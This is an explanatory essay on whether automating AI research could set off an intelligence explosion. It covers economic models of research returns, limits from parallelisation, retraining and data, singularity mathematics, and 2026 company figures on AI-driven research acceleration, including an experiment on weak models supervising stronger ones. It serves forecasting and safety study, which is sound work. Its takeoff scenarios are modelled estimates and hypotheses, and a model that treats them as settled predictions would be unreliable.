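Research gets close to the ceiling only if AI labour is plentiful. Suppose a company's AI systems supply a hundred times as much labour as its human researchers, and σ is 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research output is about 5.5 times the human level, and ten times more AI labour would raise it only to 5.8. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, output is about 68 times the human level, and the same increase in AI labour would roughly triple it, to about 207.

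Tadepalli's model produces an explosion only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. *Efficiency returns* are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. *Capability returns* are the number of times the ceiling doubles for each such doubling. Both must exceed 1, and the smaller determines how strongly progress eventually accelerates.

### Are both improving fast enough?

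Tadepalli's central estimate of capability returns is 3.45. No one can directly observe what share of research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli infers its growth from METR's time horizons, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Given how task lengths vary in METR's test suite, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software.

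The evidence for a return of 3.45 is thin. The estimate of how much work consists of very long tasks comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. Including tasks of over an hour lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 has nearly the same effect, and making both changes lowers the figure to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they are a poor guide to work such as choosing a research direction, which may be the hardest to automate.

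Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff:

efficiency returns = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates of continuous annual growth. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17, based on the falling cost of running openly available models. Two others, based on training costs, are 0.99 and 0.92. The last, only 0.09, also concerns training but counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, which are the ones most likely to continue if the stock of chips stopped growing. Using the estimate of 1.17 alone would raise efficiency returns to about 1.36. Counting computing power for experiments as a research input, along with staff, would lower them to 0.8.

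To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different values for the six inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs. Only the efficiency return was too low in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

The 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli chose the input ranges to cover published evidence that is noisy and comes from a period when people did most of the research. The model also leaves out important influences in both directions. It omits limits on computing power for experiments, which could prevent some of the simulated explosions, and it excludes an explosion driven by AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue.

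The simulation is more useful for identifying what researchers need to measure, which is mainly the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

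Tasks that only people can do would stop the acceleration only if AI took them over too slowly. Tadepalli's model can produce an explosion even though some human tasks always remain. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. If AI could do every task, human work would no longer limit the acceleration.

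### Data and slow feedback

Models have learned mainly from text on the internet and from examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

Developers have partly overcome the shortage of training data in mathematics and programming. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most past improvements in algorithms had the same effect as giving the model more data. If that remains true, better algorithms would also ease the shortage.

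This method works best where checking an answer is quick and reliable, so it suits AI research better than fields such as biology.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. The software feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could become extremely good at programming, mathematics and improving itself while advancing much more slowly elsewhere. In that case, a shortage of data would limit which abilities accelerated but would not stop the loop.

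Even within AI research, some results are much harder to check than others. An AI can quickly measure whether a change makes a model cheaper to run. Finding out whether a new network design is better may take a large training run, so this problem overlaps with the shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and think this is likely to cause temporary "growth spurts".

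A spurt of progress would end once the processes that AI can't improve accounted for most of the computing power a system uses. If they use half of it at the start, the whole system can become at most twice as efficient, however little the rest comes to use. A process may also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Progress would speed up again only if AI learned to improve the remaining processes too.

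### Too many researchers at once

Jones's equation accounts for duplicated work through λ but puts no limit on how fast an enormous workforce could make progress. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that such a limit exists and could slow or even prevent an explosion.

Two things limit how much extra chips and AI researchers can speed up AI research. Many experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

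Trammell uses the term *parallelization technology* for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, which would explain why parallelization technology has attracted so little attention as a limit.

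What happens after full automation depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing AI workforce, the usual results hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Adding such a limit to Jones's equation gives a sense of the possible delay. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.72 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. If all the AI researchers can work usefully at once, progress becomes ten times faster in about 23 months. If each doubling of software quality doubles the AI workforce but increases the number who can usefully work at once by only 80% (a factor of 2^0.85), the tenfold speedup takes about 47 months. If that number grows by less than about 65% with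 each doubling, progress slows down, even though r is still 1.39.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records. Trammell accepts that replacing human researchers could therefore greatly increase how many can work together, but this would raise the limit only once. He adds that research could also speed up without more researchers, for example by making each AI more intelligent. Developers might also make their AI researchers think less alike. Copies of one model currently tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

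There is hardly any evidence on how quickly this limit would rise. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Researchers could then see when extra agents began to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools postponed that point. Because AI can help build such tools, coordination problems seem more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent it. Still, an estimate of r above 1 is not enough to show that progress would accelerate.

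### If the stock of chips keeps growing

A software intelligence explosion has to overcome all these limits with a fixed stock of chips, but AI companies keep buying more. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. They cite an estimate that the stock of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

More chips would not relieve a shortage of experiments if companies used them to train proportionately larger models. If a company doubles both its computing power for research and the computing power it uses to train its largest model, it can run only as many full-size experiments as before.

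Suppose companies kept their largest models the same size, and research effort grew as fast as the stock of chips. With r at 1.39, software would become about five times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that AI software as a whole is actually improving between 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. So even if a shortage of experiments ruled out an explosion, AI software could keep improving at a pace comparable to today's as long as the stock of chips kept growing that fast.

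## Could progress reach a singularity in the mathematical sense?

In 1985 the price of computing power was halving about every four years, thanks to human computer scientists. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff asked what would happen once computers could do those scientists' work.

In Ord's simplified version of the model, AI provides all the labour needed to make computers faster. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, each doubling of computer speed then takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third takes half a year, and so on, and computers become infinitely fast after 4 years.

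Solomonoff's own version includes human researchers and a budget:

dc/dt = R x

growth rate of x = a c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, relative to its starting size, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. The constant a is set so that x would double every four years if the community never grew. R is annual spending on artificial researchers, measured so that an R of 1 buys, at the starting price, as many artificial researchers as there are human ones. The community becomes infinite after about four and a half years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and a little over 21 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long because computing power keeps getting cheaper.

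### What an infinity signals

Solomonoff didn't expect an infinite number of researchers. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid near that point. He had the least confidence in the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate, since that had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. With the middle budget, he still thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

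Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found few people, if any, who considered infinite progress plausible. Some economists have gone further and rejected any equation that leads to infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg objects that a model needn't hold for ever to be useful. Exponential growth can't continue for ever either, yet it often describes the early part of a process well.

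When a model predicts infinite growth on a certain date, the prediction doesn't show how long before that date the model will stop working. As *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts, a 1960 model of world population fitted two thousand years of data and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth left the predicted curve around 1970, more than fifty years before that date.

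### How much feedback does a singularity need?

The simplest equation for AI that improves itself is:

dA/dt = k A^p

A is the AI's capability, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. Once AI does all the research, Jones's equation takes this form with p = 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 whenever r is.

If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so all the doublings together take a finite time. With Chan and colleagues' central figures, p is 1.39 and software quality becomes infinite about 19 months after full automation, only about two months after progress has become ten times faster. Chan and colleagues don't take this infinity literally, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

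The roboticist Hans Moravec explored how weak the feedback could be and still produce a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Computer speed then grows exponentially if people add knowledge at a steady rate, but becomes infinite in a finite time if computers do the research and add knowledge in proportion to their speed. He thought it too optimistic to assume that each addition multiplies speed, since new discoveries make some old ones obsolete. He still found a singularity when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when it grew in direct proportion to knowledge.

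In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that any value of p above 1 gives a singularity, though perhaps a very distant one. Suppose A starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year. It becomes infinite after 1 year if p is 2, after 10 years if p is 1.1, and after 100 years if p is 1.01. In the last case, A would be 10^100 times its original size by year 90, so the real process would have met some limit long before A became infinite.

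Growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. An example is:

dA/dt = k A log A

Here the growth rate is proportional to log A, so each doubling of A raises it by a fixed amount, rather than by a fixed proportion as it does when p is above 1. That difference removes the singularity. Under the A log A equation, A is squared over each period of a fixed length. If it goes from 2 to 4 in the first year, it reaches 16 in the second, 256 in the third and 65,536 in the fourth, but it is finite at every date.

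Kurzweil preferred an equation of this kind. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg describes, he argued that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, so its total value grows in proportion to n log n for n users. Ord gives a similar reason for AI research. If each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the others publish more, progress might be proportional to A log A, where A is the number of researchers. He admits that this is a narrow target. Growth could easily fall below A log A if researchers duplicate one another's work or ideas get harder to find.

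### Feedback comes in rounds

These equations all treat feedback as instantaneous, so that research speeds up the moment A rises. But developers have to train, test and deploy a new AI system before it can help build its successor, so each round of feedback can take months. Ord compares this feedback to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the louder sound takes that long to reach the microphone.

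Ord shows that such delays make a singularity much harder to reach. Each round of feedback adds a finite amount to A. If every round takes at least some minimum time, however short, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so A can't become infinite on any date, no matter how quickly the gains grow.

A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. Rounds meet the condition if each takes half as long as the last, but not if they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, because the total time then grows without limit.

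The total of the gains must also grow without limit, but this is a weak condition, and a gain of one unit per round is enough to meet it. The table compares two invented cases. In one, every round takes three months, and A grows tenfold in the first round, a hundredfold in the second, a thousandfold in the third, and so on. In the other, A rises by one unit per round, but each round takes half as long as the one before.

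| Rounds completed | Fixed generation time: time elapsed | A | Shrinking generation time: time elapsed | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 months | 10 | 3 months | 2 |
| 2 | 6 months | 1,000 | 4.5 months | 3 |
| 3 | 9 months | 1 million | 5.25 months | 4 |
| 4 | 12 months | 10 billion | 5.63 months | 5 |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 10^55 | 5.99 months | 11 |
| 20 | 5 years | 10^210 | Just under 6 months | 21 |

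Only the case with the shrinking generation time has a singularity, at six months. But progress in the other case is far more dramatic for as long as either is remotely realistic. With the shrinking generation time, A has reached only 21 by the time the next round would have to take less than eight seconds.

The table also shows why a falling doubling time doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. With the fixed generation time, A doubles about every four weeks in the first round and about every two weeks in the second. Its doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but A never becomes infinite.

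In the continuous equations, faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity was a narrow possibility. Once feedback comes in rounds, Ord considers it the default.

### Training runs of three months

Training a leading model is one of the slowest parts of a round, and Chan and colleagues report that it can take three months or more. In the calculation that reached infinity after 19 months, the third doubling of software quality takes less than three months, and the twentieth takes less than a day. Developers couldn't train a new model from scratch for each of those later doublings.

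If training runs never got shorter than three months, there could be at most four rounds of training a year and no singularity. Progress could still be very fast. Forethought estimates that the effective compute used to train AI has recently grown about tenfold a year. If each three-month round brought a tenfold gain, AI would make four years of progress, at the recent rate, every year.

A delay could also prevent progress from accelerating at all. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought published as a rough research note, argues that retraining from scratch would only slow the acceleration. Developers can use a more efficient training method to train a smarter model in the same time, or an equally smart one in less time. The note estimates that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times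 for the pace of progress to double. With retraining, developers would need a sixth doubling to halve the length of the training run, so the acceleration would take about 20% longer. The effect is larger in extreme scenarios where one doubling would otherwise be enough, because retraining raises the number to two.

This estimate assumes that training runs get shorter as AI gradually takes over the research. If full automation came suddenly, while runs still took 100 days, the delay would be longer. Forethought also ran a simple simulation in which algorithms at first improve about ten times as fast as they do today. The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good.

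| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The simulation can reach infinity because it sets no minimum time for a round of feedback. Ord argues that any such minimum would remove the infinity, though much of the earlier acceleration could still happen. The important question is then how short training could become. Ten halvings would cut a 100-day run to less than two and a half hours, but Forethought warns that retraining could cause much longer delays if developers can't spread the work across enough chips. It tentatively concludes that an explosion starting with three-month training runs would be unlikely to finish within ten months.

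That conclusion has an exception, because developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training run, for instance by training it further, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. Forethought accepts that large gains of this kind could allow a much faster take-off. Chan and colleagues also mention this way around the delay, but say it is unclear how much progress it allows.

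Ord doubts that the fastest improvements could go far by themselves. An AI agent might redesign its own harness in seconds, but he expects it would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. Better methods for the main training run, by contrast, take months to develop, and replacing the technology used to print the most advanced chips could take decades. Repeated improvement of one model would therefore probably make the average round of improvement much shorter, but not close to instantaneous.

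*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a mathematical paper from September 2026, models AI progress with a lag between each improvement and its effect on research. The paper finds that as research speeds up, this lag becomes the limit on progress. It also finds that feedback strong enough to amplify progress at one level of capability doesn't guarantee that growth will continue indefinitely.

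### Infinite scores

Some measures of AI could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI makes an average of one mistake every 10 hours of work, then one every 100, then one every 1,000. If it stopped making mistakes, the average time between them would be infinite, but its reliability would only have reached 100%. Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics for an infinity that disappears when one measures the same thing differently.

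METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An AI that could do the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long they were, would have an infinite time horizon. But it might still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from a few examples or having original ideas. So even if time horizons were rising along a curve that reached infinity on a particular date, that would not imply that superintelligence would arrive then.

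Software efficiency, which many models of an intelligence explosion use, raises a similar problem. An AI with unlimited effective compute could solve a great many problems. But much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answers, and Ord isn't sure that unlimited computation would make today's kind of AI good at other tasks.

### Ceilings on capability

Even if the generation time could keep shrinking, AI would eventually stop improving. Ord describes several ceilings that it might reach:

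- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict every chaotic system.
- **Resources.** The best possible AI would still have only the matter and energy within its reach.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of program.
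- **Data.** An AI can't easily learn skills that its training data don't cover.

Improvement might also stall before reaching any of these ceilings, because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. Ord criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would end in something close to perfect rationality. If improvement stopped at one of the lower ceilings, the resulting AI could be very capable but still far from the best possible.

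Forethought estimates that once AI has automated AI research, software could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching effective limits. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. The range is wide because nobody knows how good AI software can get.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely to end a period of acceleration. If each round also improves AI by a constant factor until AI nears a ceiling, an intelligence explosion would go through four phases. The table illustrates them with an invented case in which AI capability doubles each round. The generation time starts at 12 months and halves each round until it reaches a minimum of 1.5 months.

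| Phase | Generation time | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 12 months | Exponential, doubling every year |
| AI takes over the research | Falls from 12 months to 1.5 | Faster than exponential |
| AI does the research at full speed | 1.5 months | Exponential, about 256-fold a year |
| AI approaches a ceiling | 1.5 months, with smaller gains | Levels off |

Someone who saw successive rounds take 12, 6 and 3 months might predict a singularity at 24 months, by which time infinitely many ever-shorter rounds would have finished. In fact, AI would have completed only five rounds by then and be 32 times as capable as at the start. The forecaster would be wrong about the singularity but right that progress was speeding up dramatically. If the ceiling on capability were high enough, AI would be a thousand times as capable after about 32 months, compared with ten years at the original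 pace.

Measurements during the acceleration couldn't settle whether a singularity lay ahead. That depends on how progress would continue at every higher level of capability, and researchers can observe only the levels AI has already passed. Even monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not show that a singularity was coming, because growth rates could keep rising by ten percentage points a month without progress ever becoming infinite. For the same reason, an estimate of r above 1 is evidence of acceleration over the range measured, but much weaker evidence about what happens later. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly the rounds were getting shorter.

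The minimum time between generations prevents progress from becoming literally infinite, but it doesn't limit how much AI can improve in each generation. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of progress at the human pace every year.

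## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

In 2026 the leading AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does, and these figures rose steeply over the year. But most of them measure how much work AI has taken over, and a company can hand over a lot of work without making its research much faster.

### Anthropic's code and its automation index

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably conservative, because Anthropic's system for crediting code to Claude misses some of the lines it wrote, and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or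 more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026 the company polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Some respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

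In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5. A Reuters report, The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, puts the March figure at 1%, so nearly all of the rise took place within five months.

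Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders can't check. Even if the ratings are right, it isn't obvious what they imply about speed, because the same index could go with different speedups. Suppose the index weighted each task by the time people used to spend on it. If the 26% that Claude leads took no human time at all and nothing else changed, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much research. If Claude also halved the time people spend on the 64% or so where it collaborates, the staff could do about 2.4 times as much.

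### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

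By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an AI agent's running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or the reverse, and a researcher might start four agents and use only one result.

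The agents still need help. Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also classified the agents' output by purpose. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

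One of OpenAI's measures, the number of experiments per active experimenter, comes closer to measuring research progress. In August it reached its highest level since the data began in January 2025. But the company's computing power also grew a great deal over that period, so AI may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, though it believes that agents are accelerating research meaningfully.

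### Where agents beat researchers, and where they don't

AI is strongest where someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure the result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so they don't mean Anthropic can now train its real models 52 times as fast.

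Anthropic has also tried agents on a more open problem, whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of that gap in about a week. A team of agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that companies sell.

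Research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only what came before, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the two choices. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's choice to the human's in 64% of 129 cases, compared with 51% for the company's best model of November 2025. Because the human choices in this test were all bad ones, Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad human choices were equally common, Claude would win roughly 40% of the time, which is impressive but doesn't make its judgement better than the researchers'.

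Experiments outside the AI companies suggest that agents stop finding improvements sooner than people do. METR studied attempts to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, it estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress had nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are suggestive at best.

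Difficult debugging is another weakness. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Writing code is only part of research, so speeding it up helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the week's work takes 65% as long as before, and the researcher gets about 1.5 times as much done. Even if the coding took no time at all, the researcher would get only about 1.7 times as much done. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as its engineers now merge so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

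Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work.

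Adding researchers might also yield few new improvements. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a company's AI becomes about four times as efficient each year. With ten times as many researchers, the gain might rise to 40-fold a year. But if people had already been finding most of the practical improvements, it might rise only to 8-fold or 4.8-fold. Efficiency would then double three times or about 2.3 times a year instead of twice, so progress would be 50% or only 13% faster. In Jones's equation, that would require λ, the benefit of a larger workforce, to be 0.18 or 0.05. Such low values are plausible only if something else, such as a shortage of chips, held the extra researchers back.

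Anthropic replies that great insights in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, people could spend most of their time choosing them and leave the rest to Claude, so each researcher would direct far more work than before. This is a good argument that AI is speeding up research, but it doesn't show by how much.

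METR's studies of productivity point to smaller gains than Anthropic's poll. In 2025 METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. Technical workers in a survey published in May 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study measured people's work and the later one asked for their own estimates, which tend to be too favourable. Still, Cunningham and colleagues see a clear upward trend in the reports. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly. That is consistent with the broad measures, since the ECI rose in 2026 at about its usual rate.

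### Feedback as a chain

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into steps to find out whether gains of this size could produce further gains. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is their product. If a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

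Because the elasticities multiply, one weak step weakens the whole loop. If researchers already had all the labour they could use and were limited only by chips, more capable AI would add nothing to research effort, and the loop's strength would be zero however large the other elasticities were.

As before, progress accelerates without more people or chips only if this loop and the direct one, whose strength is 1 − β, add up to more than 1. Let a be the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability, and b the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. With λ now measuring the effect of research effort as a whole, the condition is:

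1 − β + λab > 1

Subtracting 1 from both sides, adding β and dividing by β gives:

r × a × b > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, λ/β, as before. If AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, a × b equals 1 and the condition becomes the familiar r > 1. The new version also works while people still do much of the research, so it can be applied to the present.

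### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r from growth rates, as Ho and Whitfill did. An estimate from 2024 has algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. Research staff and the computing power for experiments have also grown about threefold a year, so:

r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

For b, they need a scale of capability, and they choose one on which each extra ECI point is the same proportional gain. Across models in Epoch AI's data, doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points to the ECI score. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, b is about 6.5 on this scale. On the same scale, a is the proportional increase in research effort from one ECI point. The condition for acceleration is then:

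a > 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Gaining one ECI point takes an improvement of about 15% in algorithmic efficiency. With r at 1, research effort has to grow in the same proportion as efficiency to keep progress at the same rate, so each point must raise research effort by at least 15%. If it raises effort by more than that, progress speeds up. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

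The gain per point is estimated as an average, because nobody has measured the effect of a single point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. If AI has since made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point is the sixteenth root of 4, or about 9%. The table gives the result for other productivity gains, including the range from METR's survey.

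| Gain in productivity over 16 ECI points | Average gain per point |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% |
| 2 times | 4% |
| 4 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 15% |

On these figures, AI would have had to make researchers about ten times as productive to start a self-sustaining acceleration.

### How far below the threshold?

The fourfold gain behind the 9% is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only people's own output, while research effort includes chips. If staff account for a third of research effort, as some cost estimates suggest, and labour and chips can partly replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of 1), making people four times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, and the gain per point falls to 3%.

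The estimate could also be too low. Anthropic's staff were rating Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the lead of a different model, Opus 4.8. Also, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became more useful. If the first eight points made researchers 1.2 times as productive and the next eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be about 16% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

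The threshold is no more certain than the estimate, because it depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to several growth rates they cite, assuming that research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | r | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
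| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest rate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. A gain of 3% would fall short in every row. If the stock of chips were fixed, however, improvements that mainly help larger models would add less to capability, and the required gain would be higher.

The paper also describes a way to estimate *a* from what companies spend. In this method, *a* is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that reflects how much a smarter AI is worth compared with more copies of the old one. The paper puts that number at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up at least half of research spending, and at the low end of the range even the whole budget would not be quite enough. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a quarter to a half of the budget would be enough.

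Companies don't publish the share of their research spending that goes to AI systems doing research. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues think that spending on AI systems that do research is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. Another year of rapid growth could change that.

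Most of these calculations put current feedback below the threshold, and the corrections for overestimated productivity and for chips seem better founded than the assumptions needed to reach the threshold. The size of the gap is very uncertain. In a research note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Chan and colleagues also think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

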